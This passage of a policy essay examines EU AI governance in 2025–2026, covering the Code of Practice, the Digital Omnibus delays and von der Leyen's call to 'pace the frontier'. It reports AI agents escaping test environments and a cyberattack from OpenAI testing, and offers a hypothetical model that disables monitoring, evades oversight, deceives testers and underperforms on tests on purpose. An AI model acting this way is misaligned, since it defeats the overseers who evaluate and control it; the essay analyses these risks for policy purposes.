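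This division of labour is reasonable as long as the other laws apply in time, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. It also works less well for problems that only the model's developer can see or fix, such as bias from the training data.

An early test came when xAI's model Grok produced many sexualised images of real people on the platform X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, one of the laws that the chairs had named, but the images had already spread. A compulsory assessment might have caught the problem before release.

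The chairs made some concessions to their critics in the final text. It says developers "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Benifei thought important provisions on rights had been secured and that supervision would now be decisive. In their closing statement, however, the chairs still asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

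Some critics also found the compulsory list too speculative. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the March draft, Hugging Face argued that the list would shut out smaller developers and researchers, and wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns. The later attack on Hugging Face shows that cyber offence was an immediate concern, though it doesn't refute the company's point about the burden on small developers.

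People worried about catastrophic risk wanted stronger measures. The think tank The Future Society complained that the AI Office would receive a company's report only when the model was already reaching the market. Under the final text, the AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 working days late if the company immediately sends a shorter one. The Code's own chairs asked for a reporting channel for whistleblowers, regular updates to the chapter, and an expansion of the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

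### One model, two dangers

Suppose a company that has signed the Code finishes a new model that can work on software for a day without help. Its business customers will also use the model to sort job applications.

The company must assess loss of control regardless of its own view of the danger. It might start with a scenario in which the model, while working on the company's own code, disables the software that monitors it. It would review incidents elsewhere, including the escape of OpenAI's agents. Then it would test whether the model can evade monitoring, copy itself or improve other models, and whether it tends to deceive its testers or resist changes to its goals. The tests must draw out the model's full ability, because a model that recognises a test may perform badly on purpose.

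Suppose the company decided beforehand that it would need stronger safeguards for any model that evades monitoring in 20% or more of attempts. The new model does so in 16%, but the company also set a safety margin of five percentage points, so it has to act from 15% upwards. It must improve the monitoring or restrict access, then repeat the assessment before release. A company with a 40% limit could have released the same model unchanged, if it could justify that limit to the AI Office.

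Discrimination is treated differently, because the company must consider it but doesn't have to test for it at this stage. Suppose the company tests anyway, giving the model a million pairs of equally good applications, one with a German-sounding name and one with a Turkish-sounding name. The model prefers the applicant with the German-sounding name 530,000 times, which is 60,000 more than it prefers the other. This harm is significant and could spread to every customer.

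But the company's previous, weaker model had preferred the German-sounding name 560,000 times. The company can therefore argue that the bias is not specific to the most advanced abilities and is not a systemic risk. If the AI Office accepts this argument, the company doesn't have to estimate the harm from the bias, set a limit for it or justify the release in light of it. It only has to describe in its report how it drew up its list of risks.

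The answer would change if the new model could infer from the wording of an application that a woman was probably pregnant, and weaker models could not. The discrimination would then depend on an advanced ability, so the company would have to assess it in full. It could still use something other than measurable tiers to decide what was acceptable, if tiers did not suit the risk.

Developers may also have to consider discrimination after a model's release. If the model's involvement in a serious incident leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the company must send a first report within 15 days of learning of it. It may also have to reassess the model, though by then some applicants will already have missed out on jobs.

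The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer on the website of the evaluator METR, has the same structure. It details the four compulsory dangers, then provides for any others the developer identifies.

### Who signed and what they report

On 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Kroet (2025) reported that twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the code. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Bertuzzi (2025) also names OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

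Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in some respects, since Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators, but companies can choose another way to comply. xAI signed the safety chapter, which includes the assessment of loss of control, but rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency. No large Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list of signatories.

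An earlier version of the Commission's list of signatories names 28 companies besides xAI, and a more recent one names 21. Eight small firms have left the list and one has joined, and the Commission has not explained the changes. This hardly affects the safety chapter, because most signatories don't build models that it covers. The chairs' examples of covered models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

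Outsiders can't easily tell how well these companies have reported. Companies must give the AI Office their risk framework and a report on each new model, and normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Office has to keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission's page on the Code doesn't list which companies have filed which documents. The December 2024 draft would have required companies to publish their frameworks and reports, with sensitive passages removed. The final text requires only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

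Several companies published safety frameworks and test results before the Code existed, so their current publications are weak evidence that it changed their behaviour. Incident reports are even harder for the public to see. A signatory must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, but the chapter does not require the company or the AI Office to publish that report.

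## Which dangers come first in EU policy in 2026?

Economic competitiveness came ahead of both kinds of danger in 2026. The EU postponed the AI Act's main protections for people screened, scored or sorted by software, and kept to its timetable for supervising the most powerful models. Its leaders talked a lot about losing control of AI, but the laws they passed put no new duties on developers to prevent it.

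### The Digital Omnibus and the high-risk rules

In EU usage, an omnibus is a single law that amends several others. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 and called it simplification. The part that amends the AI Act has become law. The Parliament and national ministers formally adopted it in June 2026, according to Leaseurope, the federation of Europe's leasing companies. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, gives 27 July as the date it took effect, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems would have begun.

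| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
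| Ban on AI designed to make child abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponed duties include human oversight, risk management and checks on training data, which came from the 2019 ethics guidelines. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, attributes the delay to the need to finish technical standards and guidelines and set up national authorities first. Late standards are a real problem, because a developer can hardly prove that its software is accurate enough before anyone has defined how accurate it must be. But the EU could have dealt with this by delaying only the fines.

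The delay may also have permanent effects. The 2024 Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. The Commission proposed moving that cut-off along with the deadline. Under that proposal, a company that starts selling a hiring tool in March 2027 could keep selling it for years without ever meeting the duties. Rejected applicants could still invoke the ban on discrimination and their right not to face a purely automated decision. But they would first have to find out that the tool had treated them unfairly, and the postponed documentation would have made that easier.

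The omnibus also strengthened some protections. After the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, lawmakers banned AI designed to make child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, which the Code of Practice only asks developers to consider. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that developers also have a broader legal basis for handling personal data to detect bias. To check whether its software disadvantages applicants of Turkish origin, a company has to know which applicants are of Turkish origin, so this change helps against discrimination but somewhat reduces privacy.

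### What would change in data protection

The package's other main part would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It has moved more slowly and was still under negotiation in spring 2026. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises two changes that matter for AI.

The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with code numbers, keeps the key, and gives the records to an AI company. If the company has no means of identifying the patients, the records would not count as personal data for that company, and the GDPR would not restrict what it did with them. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities objected that this went further than the case law the Commission relied on, and that companies might look for loopholes.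 In the hospital example, a rare disease, a year of birth and a postcode can be enough to identify a patient, and the company would benefit from not checking.

Companies could also rely on their "legitimate interest" to train or run AI on personal data without asking for consent. According to Inside Privacy, they would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights and limit the data they use. This would change less than it seems, because the authorities already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training a model.

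National governments resisted the first change. On 20 February 2026 Cyprus, then chair of the Council, circulated a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the draft dropped the new definition of personal data entirely. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that it also appeared to drop changes to the rules on automated decisions and to the definition of scientific research, and welcomed this. The draft is not binding, but it suggests that Cyprus did not expect enough governments to support the Commission's version.

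### How Vienna responded

The Digital Humanism Initiative published *In Defense of Dignity and Independence* on 1 September 2025, before the omnibus was proposed, in response to American threats against the EU over its digital laws. The Initiative argues that these laws, including the AI Act and the GDPR, prevent a few very large corporations from exercising arbitrary power. The American government says the laws restrict free speech and fair competition. The Initiative replies that the government really objects to limits on American technology companies, and warns that some Europeans have begun calling for "deregulation" under American pressure.

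According to the statement, the European Parliament's petitions committee decided to keep the movement's petition open, so the Parliament and civil society can raise objections if the EU backs down. Eleven weeks later the Commission proposed the omnibus.

The Initiative is less convincing when it calls the argument that regulation hinders innovation "demonstrably false", because it cites no evidence. Rules do cost companies money. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) put the savings from the Commission's twelve omnibus proposals, most of them on other subjects, at about €17 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the EU's economic output. A defender of the digital laws could admit that they cost money and still reasonably say that the protection is worth more than its share of that sum.

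On 25 November 2025, six days after the Commission published the package, Marc Rotenberg spoke in the movement's lecture series. He founded the research centre CAIDP, which had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice. CAIML, the TU Wien centre that hosts the series, announced that he would discuss red lines and, under the heading "Simplification, or a roll-back of core digital rights", the events in Brussels, including the postponement of the AI Act and a weakening of the GDPR. The postponement has since become law, while the Council's draft removed several of the GDPR changes that worried privacy groups most.

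The September statement says that AI brings dangers as great as its benefits, but it doesn't mention losing control of a system. Its central question is who steers the technology. The digital humanists saw the retreat from existing law as the year's urgent threat, and they began opposing it well before the summer's incidents with AI agents.

### The AI Office's new powers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, the day most high-risk duties had been due to begin. Its AI Office can now demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If that is not enough, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

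The Act sets the same maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules as for breaking the model rules, so on paper it treats them as equally serious. But in August, only the model rules had an enforcer with working powers. This does not prove that lawmakers feared catastrophe more than discrimination, because the safety duties were also simpler to apply. They cover perhaps five to fifteen large companies, and the Code of Practice already explained how to comply, whereas the high-risk rules cover thousands of firms that were still waiting for standards.

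Developers still have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the Act. The attack on Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's internal testing, so the Office would have to settle whether the Act covered the models involved before it could act. The Office can also ask a company for documents without announcing it, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence of inaction.

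Orrick reports that the omnibus expanded the AI Office's role. The Commission had proposed that the Office, rather than national authorities, supervise applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An office that can examine both a chatbot and the model behind it is better placed to trace where a harmful answer came from. These powers could serve people who worry about discrimination as well as those who worry about losing control of AI.

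### "Pace the frontier"

Ursula von der Leyen spoke about both subjects in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her warning that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She also mentioned agents that had escaped their test environments. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were telling politicians "that it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that help to build their own successors. She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

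In 2026, the Commission's president told the Parliament that self-improving AI was a reason to act. The Commission's expert group had dropped the subject from the main text of its 2019 guidelines.

The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) quotes her as saying she would "invite the main frontier labs for a discussion" on how the Commission could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models. She also wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

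The phrase "pace the frontier" comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published four days earlier. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked competing laboratories to improve their models more slowly, let outside evaluators work inside the companies, and seek an exemption from American competition law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

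EU law forbids agreements between competitors that limit technical development, which could include a joint slowdown by AI companies. The Commission enforces this law and could tell the companies which forms of cooperation it would allow. But an agreement among the largest developers could also protect them from newcomers, and the Vienna Manifesto had asked regulators to act against technology monopolies. Letting outsiders check the slowdown and applying the same limits to every company would answer much of this objection.

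Stanciuc notes that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies, although the Commission already had enforcement powers over the same models. The meeting does not seem to have taken place by early December. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official list of quotations and initiatives from the speech, includes three items on AI: the meeting with the labs, the cooperation with partners, and a set of plans for industrial AI. None of them involves using the AI Office's powers.

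### Criticism from both sides

Rudl (2026) took the speech mainly as a promotion of AI. His article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, *Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz* ("We want artificial intelligence"), quoted von der Leyen's wish to move AI beyond screens and into factories, hospitals, farming, energy grids, self-driving cars and defence. He acknowledged that she wanted people to stay in control, but complained that AI companies had been given a say while they resisted regulation, and that their apocalyptic warnings were hard to distinguish from publicity. He argued that democratic societies have to restrain the companies as well as the technology.

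The Commission's own list partly supports him. Two of its three items on AI concern safety, but the third is the most concrete, with plans due in November for health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. The list also quotes von der Leyen as saying, "Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities." She treats safety as a condition for using more AI, a weaker commitment than the digital humanists' view that some decisions should stay with people even if machines would be more productive.

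Soares and Jahangir collected other reactions for Tech Policy Press. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the technology industry to deregulate. Both are fair points about consistency, but the evidence of danger does not depend on Amodei's word, because independent investigators had examined the Hugging Face attack and published their findings.

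People who worry about catastrophic risk were not satisfied either. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, called the speech unusually direct but said it lacked red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for what to do if nobody can show that a system is under "meaningful human control". Uuk and Vranken have different fears, but both want obligations that companies cannot negotiate away with the Commission.

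Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that Members of the European Parliament were divided, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are outside Europe. That limits the EU's power to stop development. It has more influence over sales, since a company that wants European customers has to follow the AI Act wherever it trains its models.

The strictest new law in the speech was the EU Kids Act, which the Commission proposed the next day. It would ban children under 13 from social media and those under 15 from having personal accounts. Soares and Jahangir expected it to cover AI chatbots too. The digital humanists have warned about social media since 2019, and the act would require platforms to prove that they are safe. Platforms would also have to check people's ages, which digital-rights groups have long opposed because it can mean collecting identity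 documents or face scans from everyone.

### What governments asked for and what they signed

In September, Austria and a group of other states made three demands for international rules. According to JETZT's summary, developers should take precautions that others can verify and have new models independently examined, governments should set uniform requirements and share reports of serious incidents, and an international body should carry out inspections and set binding standards. All three go further than EU law. The Code of Practice lets a developer release a model without an independent evaluation if it explains why. The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the EU has no general duty to pass these reports on to governments elsewhere. The AI Office can examine models on the European market, while the proposed body would also have authority in other countries. The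 demands as summarised concern safety rather than discrimination or corporate power, although independent experts could also test for bias.

JETZT reports that 130 countries agreed in early September on which weapons count as autonomous but have not yet published the details. The 2019 guidelines from the EU's expert group on AI named autonomous weapons as a critical concern. These weapons worry both rights campaigners and safety researchers, because a machine that selects human targets threatens the right to life whether or not people lose control of it. The AI Act does not cover purely military weapons.

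Erich Prem, who doubts that governments can control AI research, told JETZT that self-regulation works in some industries, such as the media, which must also obey laws. He said technology companies had not yet shown that it works for them. That is a good reason to be cautious about a plan to support "industry efforts".

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

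The Paris Call covers two of the subjects the group of states raised in September, but in a weaker form. The states wanted experts to examine every new model before release, whereas the Call's words "where appropriate" allow exceptions. A shared alert could still be useful. If a company had warned others in May 2026 that its agents were leaving their test environment, a competitor running a similar test could have checked its own controls before July. But companies may not send such warnings about their own failures, since the Call does not penalise those that stay silent.

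### The leaders meet in Dublin

Four days later, on 13 November, the EU's heads of government held their first meeting devoted to AI. The Next Web's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) described the agenda as "competitiveness first". The leaders had invited two outside speakers: Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI.

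The results were mostly about money. According to *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, von der Leyen expected around €30 billion for seven AI "gigafactories", very large data centres where companies could train advanced models. She thought Europe needed at least €500 billion to become technologically independent, and promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation. He said the EU would return to these in February 2027 and make AI's effects on society a central theme of its 2027 Social Summit.

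Competitiveness came first on the agenda, but the leaders could not agree on where the money would come from. Governments are still arguing over competitiveness spending in the EU's budget for 2028–2034, The Next Web reported, and the gigafactories are behind schedule. Zhao, Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges*, also concluded that questions about investment remained open.

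Safety is much cheaper. The chairs of the Code of Practice had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, who would cost €15 million a year at an assumed €150,000 each. That is a two-thousandth of the sum for the gigafactories. Data centres cost far more than officials, so the ratio does not measure leaders' priorities. But the amount is small enough that a shortage of money would be a poor excuse for understaffing the AI Office.

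### How far competitiveness explains the year

Competitiveness explains the omnibus well. In her September speech, von der Leyen said that "kickstarting Europe's economy is our number one priority", and she presented the omnibus proposals as relief for business. Late standards and American pressure also contributed. Concern for business had limits even among governments that wanted growth, since it did not persuade the Cypriot chair to keep the new definition of personal data.

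Part of the reason the EU pays attention to frontier models is that European politicians lose little by supporting a slowdown, since nearly all the companies that would have to slow down are American or Chinese. Von der Leyen told the Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to profit most from it. Slower progress at the frontier would give European firms more time to put existing models to use and Mistral more time to catch up. Her concern may still be sincere, since the summer's incidents would have alarmed any government, but her speech is weak evidence of what the EU would give up for safety.

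Dependence on American companies is also a danger in itself. In June 2026 Anthropic took its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for every customer to comply with a Trump administration order barring all non-Americans from using them. The administration cited national security, as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed how vulnerable Europe, Canada and others would be if they lost access to advanced AI. A hospital that relied on such a model could lose it overnight even if the model was working properly. The digital humanists, who devoted part of their 2026 conference to digital sovereignty, share this concern with industry ministers.

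The EU's safety rules may conflict with its support for European developers if the gigafactories succeed. So far the EU has mostly imposed its safety duties on foreign companies while offering its own developers public computing power. A European developer that used a gigafactory to train a frontier model would have to assess the risk of losing control of it, like any other developer, and the AI Office might have to restrict a model that European taxpayers had helped fund. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, partly to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and much less public money was at stake then.
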